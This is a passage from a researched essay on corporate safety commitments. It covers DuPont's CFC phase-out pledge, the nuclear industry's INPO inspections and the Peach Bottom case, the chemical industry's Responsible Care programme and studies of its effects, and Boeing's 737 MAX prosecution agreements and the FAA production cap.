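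DuPont began looking for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s. Accounts of the cost differ widely. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million for the second half of that decade, while Smith gives $3–4 million a year. Smith records no spending on substitutes in the early 1980s, and Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, says the manufacturers' programmes ended around 1981. The companies expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, said the substitutes "could never hope to compete" while CFCs remained on sale.

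This is a convincing account of the market. But a company that thought it might soon have to honour its promise would have wanted a replacement ready, whatever customers were willing to pay that year. Stopping the research made the promise harder to keep. In 1986 Joseph Glas, head of DuPont's Freon division, wrote in the *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon–Ozone–Greenhouse Issues* that substitutes were still about five years away, even if the market or the government provided a reason to develop them.

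### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and researchers argued about whether chlorine or natural causes had produced it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, began to reassess the evidence. They found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted the finding, and that September DuPont became the first large producer to support an international limit.

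A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut production of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont supported the treaty, though it had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and the EPA had wanted ten. The company held that growth in emissions was dangerous but that current emissions posed no imminent hazard. Soon after the signing, scientists published aircraft measurements over Antarctica that strongly linked chlorine to the ozone hole. DuPont still did not accept that the condition in its promise had been met.

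### February and March 1988

The promise returned to public attention when three senators wrote to DuPont asking the company to keep it. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* gives the dates of the letters.

- **22 February:** Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger challenged DuPont to honour its pledge.
- **4 March:** Heckert repeated the pledge but refused to act on it, because "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".
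- **15 March:** The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists set up by the American space agency NASA and other bodies, released its findings.
- **24 March:** Heckert told the senators that DuPont would make "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs.

The Ozone Trends Panel had reanalysed nearly all the available ozone measurements. After allowing for natural cycles, it found that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 over a band of the Northern Hemisphere that includes most of Europe and the United States. Winter losses were as high as 6.2% and on average were larger than the models had predicted. The panel thought the northern losses might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and similar gases, but it was much more confident that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. It also rejected earlier satellite reports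 of far larger global losses, which were based on wrong estimates of how the instruments had aged.

McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so DuPont had unusually good reason to trust the work. He and Steed recommended ending almost all CFC production, and senior managers agreed within a week. Heckert called the findings "important new information". The company denied that the senators' letter had influenced it, although its officials visited several senators to explain the new policy, but not Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

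DuPont's announcement gave no end date, but Glas later gave one, the turn of the century, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. Fifteen users of CFCs in foam food containers, who had an easier technical problem, agreed in April 1988 to switch by the end of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. The Cry Wolf Project, a website critical of industry's warnings about regulation, quotes DuPont's testimony in January 1990 that a phase-out by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In October 1991, after further bad news about ozone, the company adopted 1996 as its own target.

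DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995. It said that it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986, that society still needed the chemicals, and that the US government had asked it to continue. Smith still concludes that DuPont did not keep its promise. Her conclusion fits the pledge's wording, which allowed for no transition. An abrupt stop would have left owners of existing refrigerators and air conditioners short of coolant, but DuPont could have foreseen that in 1975 and said so.

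### Did the promise bind the company?

DuPont says it followed the science, as it had always said it would. Dwight Bedsole, who testified to Congress for the company, said nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. The timing partly supports this account. Heckert refused on 4 March and reversed himself on 24 March, and the panel's report was the main new evidence in between.

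DuPont's promise did not specify how much evidence would be enough. The company kept making CFCs after the discovery of the ozone hole and the aircraft measurements, then agreed to stop after a report that was still cautious about the cause of the northern ozone losses. Concern for its reputation probably affected how quickly it decided. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that a rival might announce first, and wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. The senators' letter had made the old pledge harder to ignore, though its effect on the managers is unclear.

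### Did regulation make the exit inevitable?

No law required DuPont to stop making CFCs when it announced in March 1988 that it would. The Montreal Protocol required CFCs to be cut by half, and the EPA's proposed rules matched it. The head of the EPA first called for going beyond the treaty that September, six months after DuPont's announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

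But managers respond to the laws they expect as well as those in force. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by 1986 Steed thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and that in 1988 DuPont's officials expected the panel's findings to speed up the timetable. A manager at the British producer ICI thought it had long been clear that these CFCs would eventually disappear. Expected regulation therefore explains the direction of DuPont's policy better than the promise does, though it does not show that the company had to commit itself that week.

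### Did substitutes make the exit profitable?

Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's decision chiefly by profit. The main CFCs earned little, whereas DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to require chemical skills that few rivals had. In their view, DuPont made the real decision in 1986, and the 1988 announcement only accelerated it. Dialogue Earth adds that DuPont had patented a process for making a leading substitute, HFC-134a, as early as 1980.

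Dugoua disputes the common belief that substitutes were ready before the Montreal Protocol. She counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group; a second statistical method gave about 135%. The rise was gradual, and she argues that companies hiding a finished invention would have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty was signed. Her data cover the whole industry, so they cannot show what DuPont's managers expected to earn, but they suggest that much of the work remained to be done.

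Smith found that until 1988, DuPont's spending on research into CFC substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average. Falkner reports that the company then committed more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. DuPont also held CFC prices down after the Montreal Protocol, forgoing some profit. Smith attributes this to a wish to keep customers for the substitutes.

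The profit also depended on regulation, because few customers would pay several times more for substitutes while cheap CFCs were available. If DuPont had stopped alone in 1980, its rivals could have taken its customers, and much of the ozone loss would have continued. The treaty limited those rivals too, which made the promise far cheaper to keep. CFCs made up 2% of DuPont's sales, so keeping the promise never threatened the company's survival.

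## Self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

After disasters, companies in two American industries tried to hold one another to safety promises without a treaty like the one that bound DuPont's rivals. Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year. Chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. INPO has the better reputation, but researchers have been able to test Responsible Care far more thoroughly.

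### Hostages of each other

In the standard account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to argue that self-regulation in nuclear power had been surprisingly successful. The title refers to the fear that an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public and the government against every reactor. Unlike the companies in Williamson's commercial contracts, which hand over hostages deliberately, nuclear companies never chose to depend on one another's operators, but after Three Mile Island they all knew that they did.

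Chemical companies were in a similar position. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Nash compared environmental codes across American trade associations and found that the only industries with such codes were those the public and government saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

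Companies that share a reputation each have a reason to want the others to be safe, but it may not be enough to make any of them spend money. Suppose an improvement costs a company 10, saves it 4 in expected losses from accidents and saves each of 25 other companies 1. The total benefit is 29, but the company will not pay unless the others push it, because it gets back only 4. Each of the others gains 1, which may be enough to make inspecting and complaining worthwhile. If the same benefit of 25 were spread across 1,500 companies, each would gain less than 0.02 and probably none would bother. These two cases match the sizes of the two industries, as the United States had 26 nuclear operators in 2011 and King and Lenox counted about 1,500 chemical firms.

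### INPO's inspections and ratings

In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how it worked at the time. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review. They watched crews handle simulated events and looked at how managers learned from mistakes. They did not use checklists, which INPO thought would encourage box-ticking. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

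INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. At the dinner for all the delegates, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

INPO's ratings also affected insurance. The utilities insured their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged highly rated sites less. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have put its cover at risk.

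INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to close. The two organisations met four times a year, and INPO notified the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant.

### Peach Bottom

The oil spill commission regarded the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as the case that established INPO's authority. INPO's president, Zack Pate, detailed more than three years of warnings in a confidential letter to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The record survives because the company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC with his own reply (Austin, 1988).

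In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating, a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team back to check on progress, but found the company's managers defensive. In late 1986 INPO raised the rating to a 4. The reactors kept running throughout this period, even though the NRC had also issued a critical report in June 1986 and its chairman had met the chief executive that November.

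Contractors made the complaint that led to the plant's shutdown. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control room crews more professional. The engineers told managers about the operators' conduct, got no effective response and went to the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) records that the agency confirmed information early in an investigation before ordering the shutdown on 31 March 1987. The NRC blamed "pervasive inattentiveness" among operators and the company's failure to correct it.

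According to Pate's own chronology, INPO had identified the decline 27 months before the shutdown, but neither its ratings nor pressure from other executives had fixed the problem, and the plant had stayed open after receiving a rating of 5. This supports a more modest claim than the oil spill commission's account, which credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown and said that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown.

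INPO had more influence on what happened next. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Its managers argued that the trouble was confined to Peach Bottom, because their other nuclear plant, Limerick, performed well. Pate thought Limerick was the exception, and in August 1987 he told a committee of the board that improvements were unlikely to last without changes at headquarters. The NRC also rejected the company's explanation. In September, the Los Angeles Times reported that the NRC's chairman had rebuked the executives and told them the plant would not reopen soon.

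INPO inspected Peach Bottom again that month and returned it to the lowest category. When INPO's team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He objected that the company had removed operators and plant managers but had apparently held nobody at headquarters responsible. He also asked for copies to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues and that senior management accepted full responsibility. He added that the company had already hired 29 people from outside and put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site. Five days later, on 3 February, Austin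 resigned, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). Several other senior executives also eventually lost their jobs.

The NRC had already closed the plant, so the letter's separate effect is uncertain. But Pate had bypassed the executives who were resisting him and taken the matter to people with power over them and over the company's insurance.

### Secrecy and candour

INPO shows its ratings only to utilities' chief executives and site managers, and to the insurer under supervision. It shares useful lessons with other plants after removing the site's name. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It has also questioned whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. Secrecy makes these criticisms hard to test, because people who live near a reactor cannot find out its rating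 or whether a bad one led to repairs.

The case for secrecy is that inspectors rely on what people tell them. An operator may admit a mistake to a visiting colleague but keep quiet if the admission could turn up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Executives may also be franker about a failing plant when only their peers are listening. Michael Bromwich, head of the federal offshore drilling agency, warned of a related problem, that oil companies might refuse to show inspectors from rival firms their proprietary technology.

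Peach Bottom only partly supports the argument that confidentiality makes managers candid. INPO collected years of detailed criticism in private. But in December 1987 the company refused to let it see interviews from an internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The interviews included an allegation that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. The promise of confidentiality had not made the managers candid, and Austin resigned only after the criticism had spread beyond the people who usually received it. INPO could protect what individuals tell its inspectors and still publish a plant's rating if the plant fails to improve by a fixed date.

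### Did reactors become safer?

According to the oil spill commission, American reactors became more efficient over INPO's first 30 years and had significantly fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. The commission gives INPO part of the credit. The trend alone cannot show how much INPO contributed, because every operator was a member, which left no comparison group.

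During the same period, as states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. A regulated utility could earn a return on its investment even if it ran a reactor badly, but an independent producer earned money only from the electricity it sold. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study by Davis and Wolfram, which found that the sold reactors began using dramatically more of their capacity.

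Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales, while generation rose. Profit and safety may partly coincide here, since a reactor earns nothing while it is unexpectedly shut down. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined research that used unplanned emergency shutdowns to measure the sales' effect on safety. After correcting problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. There is therefore stronger evidence that the sales did not reduce safety than that they improved it. Safety could still decline, since Hausman notes that the reactors are ageing and some may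 struggle to make a profit.

Government scrutiny also seems to have helped. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a history and statistical study of nuclear regulation, finds that a reactor whose operating licence took 10% longer to review had about 4% fewer reportable safety events once running. None of this shows that INPO was ineffective. The sold and unsold reactors were all INPO members, so comparing them can't measure its effect.

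### Codes without outside checks

Responsible Care began in Canada. The American industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), made it a condition of membership in the late 1980s. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 recommended practices. The codes told companies which procedures to have but not what results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it with a programme to use less office paper.

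Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law also restricted the penalties that competitors could impose on one another. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified weaknesses in the programme, including how hard it was to get many firms to act for a common benefit.

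Supporters hoped that meetings, shared expertise and embarrassment would get lagging members to follow the codes. King and Lenox tested this against the possibility that membership helped firms hide poor performance. If outsiders could not tell which members were following the codes, a heavily polluting firm could join, benefit from the better image and feel less pressure to improve.

### Effects on pollution and accidents

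King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of product. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that polluted more than others making similar products.

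After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Members also fell behind on the measure that compared firms with similar ones. That gap was about a ninth of the typical variation in firms' annual improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms. They were fairly confident that the programme had not helped, but more cautious about saying it had done harm. Emissions across the industry nearly halved over the period, so members were improving too, but more slowly.

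Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argued that these results could not settle the question. Companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may have found it harder to cut pollution even without the programme. The test that controlled for fixed differences between plants relied on the few plants that changed membership status and on unreliable output figures.

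To isolate the effect of membership, the researchers looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose strict local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, where those rules do not apply. If membership reduces pollution, pollution should fall at the Louisiana plant. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

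The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no effect on average, and increases of 7% to 9% in only some tests. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

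The same researchers reached a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and used regulatory pressure over pollution to account for firms' decisions to join. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. In a presentation of the work, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran defined an accident as one that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimated fall less than a quarter as large.

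Responsible Care may therefore have made plants less likely to injure people without reducing routine pollution. One possible reason is that an explosion is immediately visible and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas few people notice if a factory cuts its emissions more slowly than its rivals.

### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association decided to require independent certification. Phillips, who ran the programme, explained that its results had levelled off in some areas and that critics wanted independent oversight. The law had also caught up with the programme, only 25% of which went beyond legal requirements by 2002, compared with 87% in 1988. Some members objected to the cost, or feared that audits would replace ethics with paperwork. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on King and Lenox's research, the association replied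 that it had already replaced the old codes.

Certification became compulsory from 2005, so researchers could compare results before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, and results may have improved after 2010. But the auditors certified management systems, and a factory can have orderly procedures without lowering its emissions.

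The American Chemistry Council has since reported that its members are four times safer for workers than American manufacturing as a whole, and three times safer than the wider chemical industry. These figures may be accurate, but they do not show that audits made the members safer, because the comparison is with different companies doing different work.

### Why the two programmes differed

The four questions put to the battery company reveal one similarity and several differences between INPO and the early Responsible Care.

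| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| **What was the promise?** | High operating standards, which inspectors judged site by site | Codes of practice, with each company setting its own targets |
| **Who could change it?** | A board made up mainly of utility chief executives | A board of chemical company executives |
| **Who could enforce it?** | Other executives and the insurer, with the NRC behind them | The association, through an expulsion power it had not used |
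| **What did breaking it cost?** | Embarrassment, higher premiums and a risk of closure | Gentle pressure from other members |

INPO's better reputation is more likely due to its membership than to independent rule-making, since industry executives controlled the rules of both INPO and Responsible Care. Every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, and the operators' insurer made leaving difficult. Only 130 chemical firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and they included a disproportionate number of heavy polluters.

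The chemical programme also belonged to a lobbying organisation. Phillips wrote that good safety performance made the association's advocacy more effective. That gives the association a reason to want safer members, but also to avoid publicising those with poor safety records. The oil spill commission thought the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, was unfit to police drilling because of its record of opposing safety regulation.

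King and Lenox stress two other advantages of INPO. Nuclear utilities competed less, so they could help one another without losing customers, and the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The reactor sales suggest that limited competition may have mattered less than the regulator. About half the fleet moved into competitive markets without any clear loss of safety, while INPO and the NRC remained in place.

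In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that successful programmes assess compliance impartially, often through third parties, and rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. Responsible Care began using outside auditors in the 2000s, but no government agency was prepared to close a chemical plant for breaking the programme's codes.

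## Boeing's safety undertakings after the 737 MAX crashes

Unlike the chemical companies, Boeing made its promise to an agency that could prosecute it. In January 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people, Boeing signed a contract with the US Department of Justice that suspended a criminal charge for three years. The department declared in 2024 that Boeing had broken the contract, then agreed in 2025 to drop the charge. Meanwhile the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, limited how many 737s Boeing could build.

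### The aircraft and the crashes

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient jet from Airbus. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without costly retraining. A committee of the House of Representatives later found that Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. This contract was also a commitment device, but it penalised Boeing if the regulator required more training.

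The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing expanded the conditions in which MCAS operated. Boeing admitted in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about this change. Boeing thereby avoided simulator training, which it estimated would have cost $243.6 million. The FAA had also delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees.

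In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

### A suspended prosecution

Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it while the company carries out a list of undertakings, and drop it if the company complies. Boeing admitted conspiring to defraud the United States and promised to run a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud, particularly in its dealings with regulators and airlines. It also agreed to pay $2.51 billion.

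Most of that money was compensation. Airlines were to get $1.77 billion for losses from the grounding, less anything Boeing had already paid them, and the victims' families were to get $500 million. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, exactly what Boeing had saved on simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. The sentencing guidelines allowed a fine twice as large.

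The threat of conviction made this agreement much stronger than DuPont's pledge. Boeing had signed a confession that it could not later contest, and prosecutors could use it at trial if the company broke any term. Any buyer of the relevant business would have to accept the same obligations. The agreement also paused the time limit for bringing charges.

The agreement's main weakness was how the Justice Department monitored and enforced it. The department decided against an independent monitor because it believed that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it and that Boeing had improved its controls. Instead, Boeing reported on its own progress at least every three months. Prosecutors had "sole discretion" to decide whether Boeing had breached the agreement and how to respond, much as state attorneys general decide whether to act over OpenAI's charitable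 mission. If they found no breach, they had to ask the court to dismiss the charge six months after the agreement expired.

Later in 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, warned companies that such agreements were "not a free pass", according to NYU's *Keeping Deferred Corporate Charges Deferred*. But Boeing's agreement covered fraud, so building an unsafe aircraft would not in itself have broken it.

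### The door plug and the finding of breach

The agreement's three-year term was due to end on 7 January 2024. On 5 January, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off, but nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, not put back four bolts, and left no record of the removal.

On 14 May, less than eight weeks before the charge was due to lapse, the US Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement. It gave its reasons in an attachment to its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Between 2021 and 2023, several of Boeing's risk assessments had warned about "out-of-sequence" work, in which employees correct a missed or faulty step later than planned and may have to remove installed parts. Senior executives had prioritised moving aircraft through the factory over reducing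 such work.

The prosecutors connected this to fraud because Boeing relies on its build records when it certifies to the FAA that each new aircraft is airworthy. If those records are incomplete, the certificate may be false. Boeing's compliance department had taken no part in the risk assessments, and the prosecutors concluded that the anti-fraud programme did not adequately cover the factory. They also credited Boeing with taking "considerable steps" to improve the programme elsewhere.

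Boeing objected to the finding. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, called the department's decision to pursue charges extraordinarily aggressive and thought the door incident had motivated the decision at least as much as any material breach. The families' lawyers, who wanted a prosecution, told the court that the incident had forced the department to act. If these critics are right, the department might have let the charge lapse if the incident had not happened two days before the deadline. The department had received three years of reports from Boeing without declaring a breach, even though Boeing had identified the manufacturing risk in its own assessments.

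### The plea deal

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) lists the main terms as a $487.2 million fine, $455 million in compliance spending and an independent monitor for at least three years. The monitor would have checked Boeing's defences against fraud. JDA Solutions' *The DOJ mandates on Boeing look to designed for FRAUD not SAFETY* quotes a clause that excluded substantive review of design, engineering or manufacturing, which remained the FAA's responsibility.

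Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December. In his *Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), he objected to a clause requiring the department to choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity and inclusion. He believed this would bring race into the decision, although the department insisted it would choose on merit.

O'Connor also objected that the deal sidelined the court. The monitor would answer to the prosecutors, and Boeing could veto one of their six candidates. The court could not require Boeing to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as a condition of probation. O'Connor wrote that the department had already overseen Boeing for three years and that, if Boeing had breached the agreement, this attempt to ensure compliance had failed.

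The judge could reject the deal but not write a stricter one. Negotiations resumed, a new administration took office in January 2025, and in May the Justice Department signed an agreement with no guilty plea or independent monitor.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal penalty** | $243.6 million | $487.2 million in total | $487.2 million in total, including the amount paid in 2021 |
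| **Conviction** | None if Boeing complied | Guilty plea to a felony | None if Boeing complies |
| **Who checks compliance** | Boeing, reporting to prosecutors | Independent monitor chosen by prosecutors | Consultant chosen by Boeing, reporting to prosecutors |
| **Required compliance spending** | No set amount | $455 million | $455 million |

### Why the department settled

The 2025 agreement also gave the families another $444.5 million and required Boeing's directors to meet them. This payment and the additional fine came to $688 million, about 1% of Boeing's 2024 revenue. Compliance spending brought the total to $1.14 billion, but that included money Boeing had spent since July 2024.

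The department argued that the deal secured these benefits immediately and avoided "the uncertainty and litigation risk presented by proceeding to trial" (filing quoted in ch-aviation, 2025). A jury had already acquitted one of the technical pilots, and Boeing might contest the finding of breach. The department also thought Boeing's compliance programme had improved and the FAA was supervising the company more closely. Some of the families supported the agreement. By the department's calculation, a conviction could not have produced a larger fine, so the main things it gave up were a felony record, probation and an independent monitor.

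A conviction might also have hurt the government, because federal agencies can stop buying from a convicted company and Boeing is one of the country's main military suppliers. In March 2025, three months before the trial was due, the government chose Boeing to build its new F-47 fighter. The Justice Department did not cite the military's reliance on Boeing as a reason for settling, so its influence is unknown. But Boeing had reason to doubt that the government would stop buying from it after a conviction.

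Many of the families opposed the settlement. They argued that it let Boeing buy its way out of a conviction, removed independent oversight and did not impose the maximum fine. They also feared that the time limit for prosecution had passed, so the department could not charge Boeing again if it broke this agreement too.

### The dismissal and the appeals

O'Connor agreed with much of this in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He called the claim of litigation risk "unserious", because the department had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. Boeing had also agreed that the department alone would decide whether a breach had occurred. The acquitted pilot's central defence had been that he was a scapegoat for the company's wider failures. O'Connor noted that the department had once insisted Boeing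 could not reform without an independent monitor, but now trusted the company to choose its own consultant.

The judge nevertheless dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Under binding precedent, a judge cannot refuse to let prosecutors drop a case merely because he disagrees with them about the public interest. He found no bad faith and accepted that the Justice Department had consulted the families. Relatives had asked him to appoint a special prosecutor (Fortune, 2025), but he refused.

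Even a refusal to dismiss the charge might have achieved little. The department had in effect used a commitment device of its own by promising in the agreement not to pursue the case even if the judge denied its request.

Thirty-one families asked a federal appeals court to revive the case, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. The Fifth Circuit turned them down on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). It held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was no longer anything to challenge, and that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The judges also concluded that the Justice Department could bring the charge again if Boeing broke the terms of the new agreement, which in that respect looked stronger than the families had feared.

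In 2023 a judge ruled that the US Department of Justice had broken the law by failing to consult the families before signing the 2021 agreement, but he did not set it aside. The Fifth Circuit rejected their appeal that year as premature. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), published in The Volokh Conspiracy, their lawyer complained that the same court was now telling them they were too late. The families asked all the court's judges to reconsider, arguing that the ruling let corporate defendants exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused on 22 May and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the department's timeline of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

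Relatives had more success suing for damages. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court for the first time. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the crash.

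Investors who tried to enforce Boeing's safety promises did worse. In July an appeals court ruled that shareholders could not sue as a class over claims that Boeing had overstated its commitment to safety (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). A Delaware court then dismissed a suit seeking to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the door-plug failure (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

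### The cap on production

The FAA acted much faster than the prosecutors. The day after the door plug blew out, it grounded MAX 9s fitted with the same panel. On 24 January 2024, 19 days after the accident, it barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. Boeing builds aircraft under a certificate that the FAA controls, so the agency did not have to prove fraud or go to court. The criminal case ended in a dismissal 21 months after the cap.

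The FAA's cap stayed in place unless the agency acted, whereas the charge against Boeing would lapse if prosecutors did nothing. An enforcer's reluctance to confront a company therefore does less harm under a cap, because the company has to present evidence that it has improved to get the cap lifted.

Unlike a fixed fine, a cap also costs Boeing more as demand grows. If each MAX brings in $50 million and Boeing could sell four more a month than the cap allows, it would lose $200 million of revenue every month, not far short of the criminal penalty it paid in 2021. Not all of that revenue would be profit, and Boeing could still deliver the aircraft later, but managers would feel the pressure straight away.

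For much of 2024, Boeing built fewer MAXs than the cap allowed, because it slowed its factory to deal with quality problems and a strike then stopped work for about seven weeks. Its deliveries of all 737 models fell from 396 in 2023 to 265 in 2024, then rose to 447 in 2025. Boeing reached 38 MAXs a month in the spring of 2025, and in October the FAA let it build 42.

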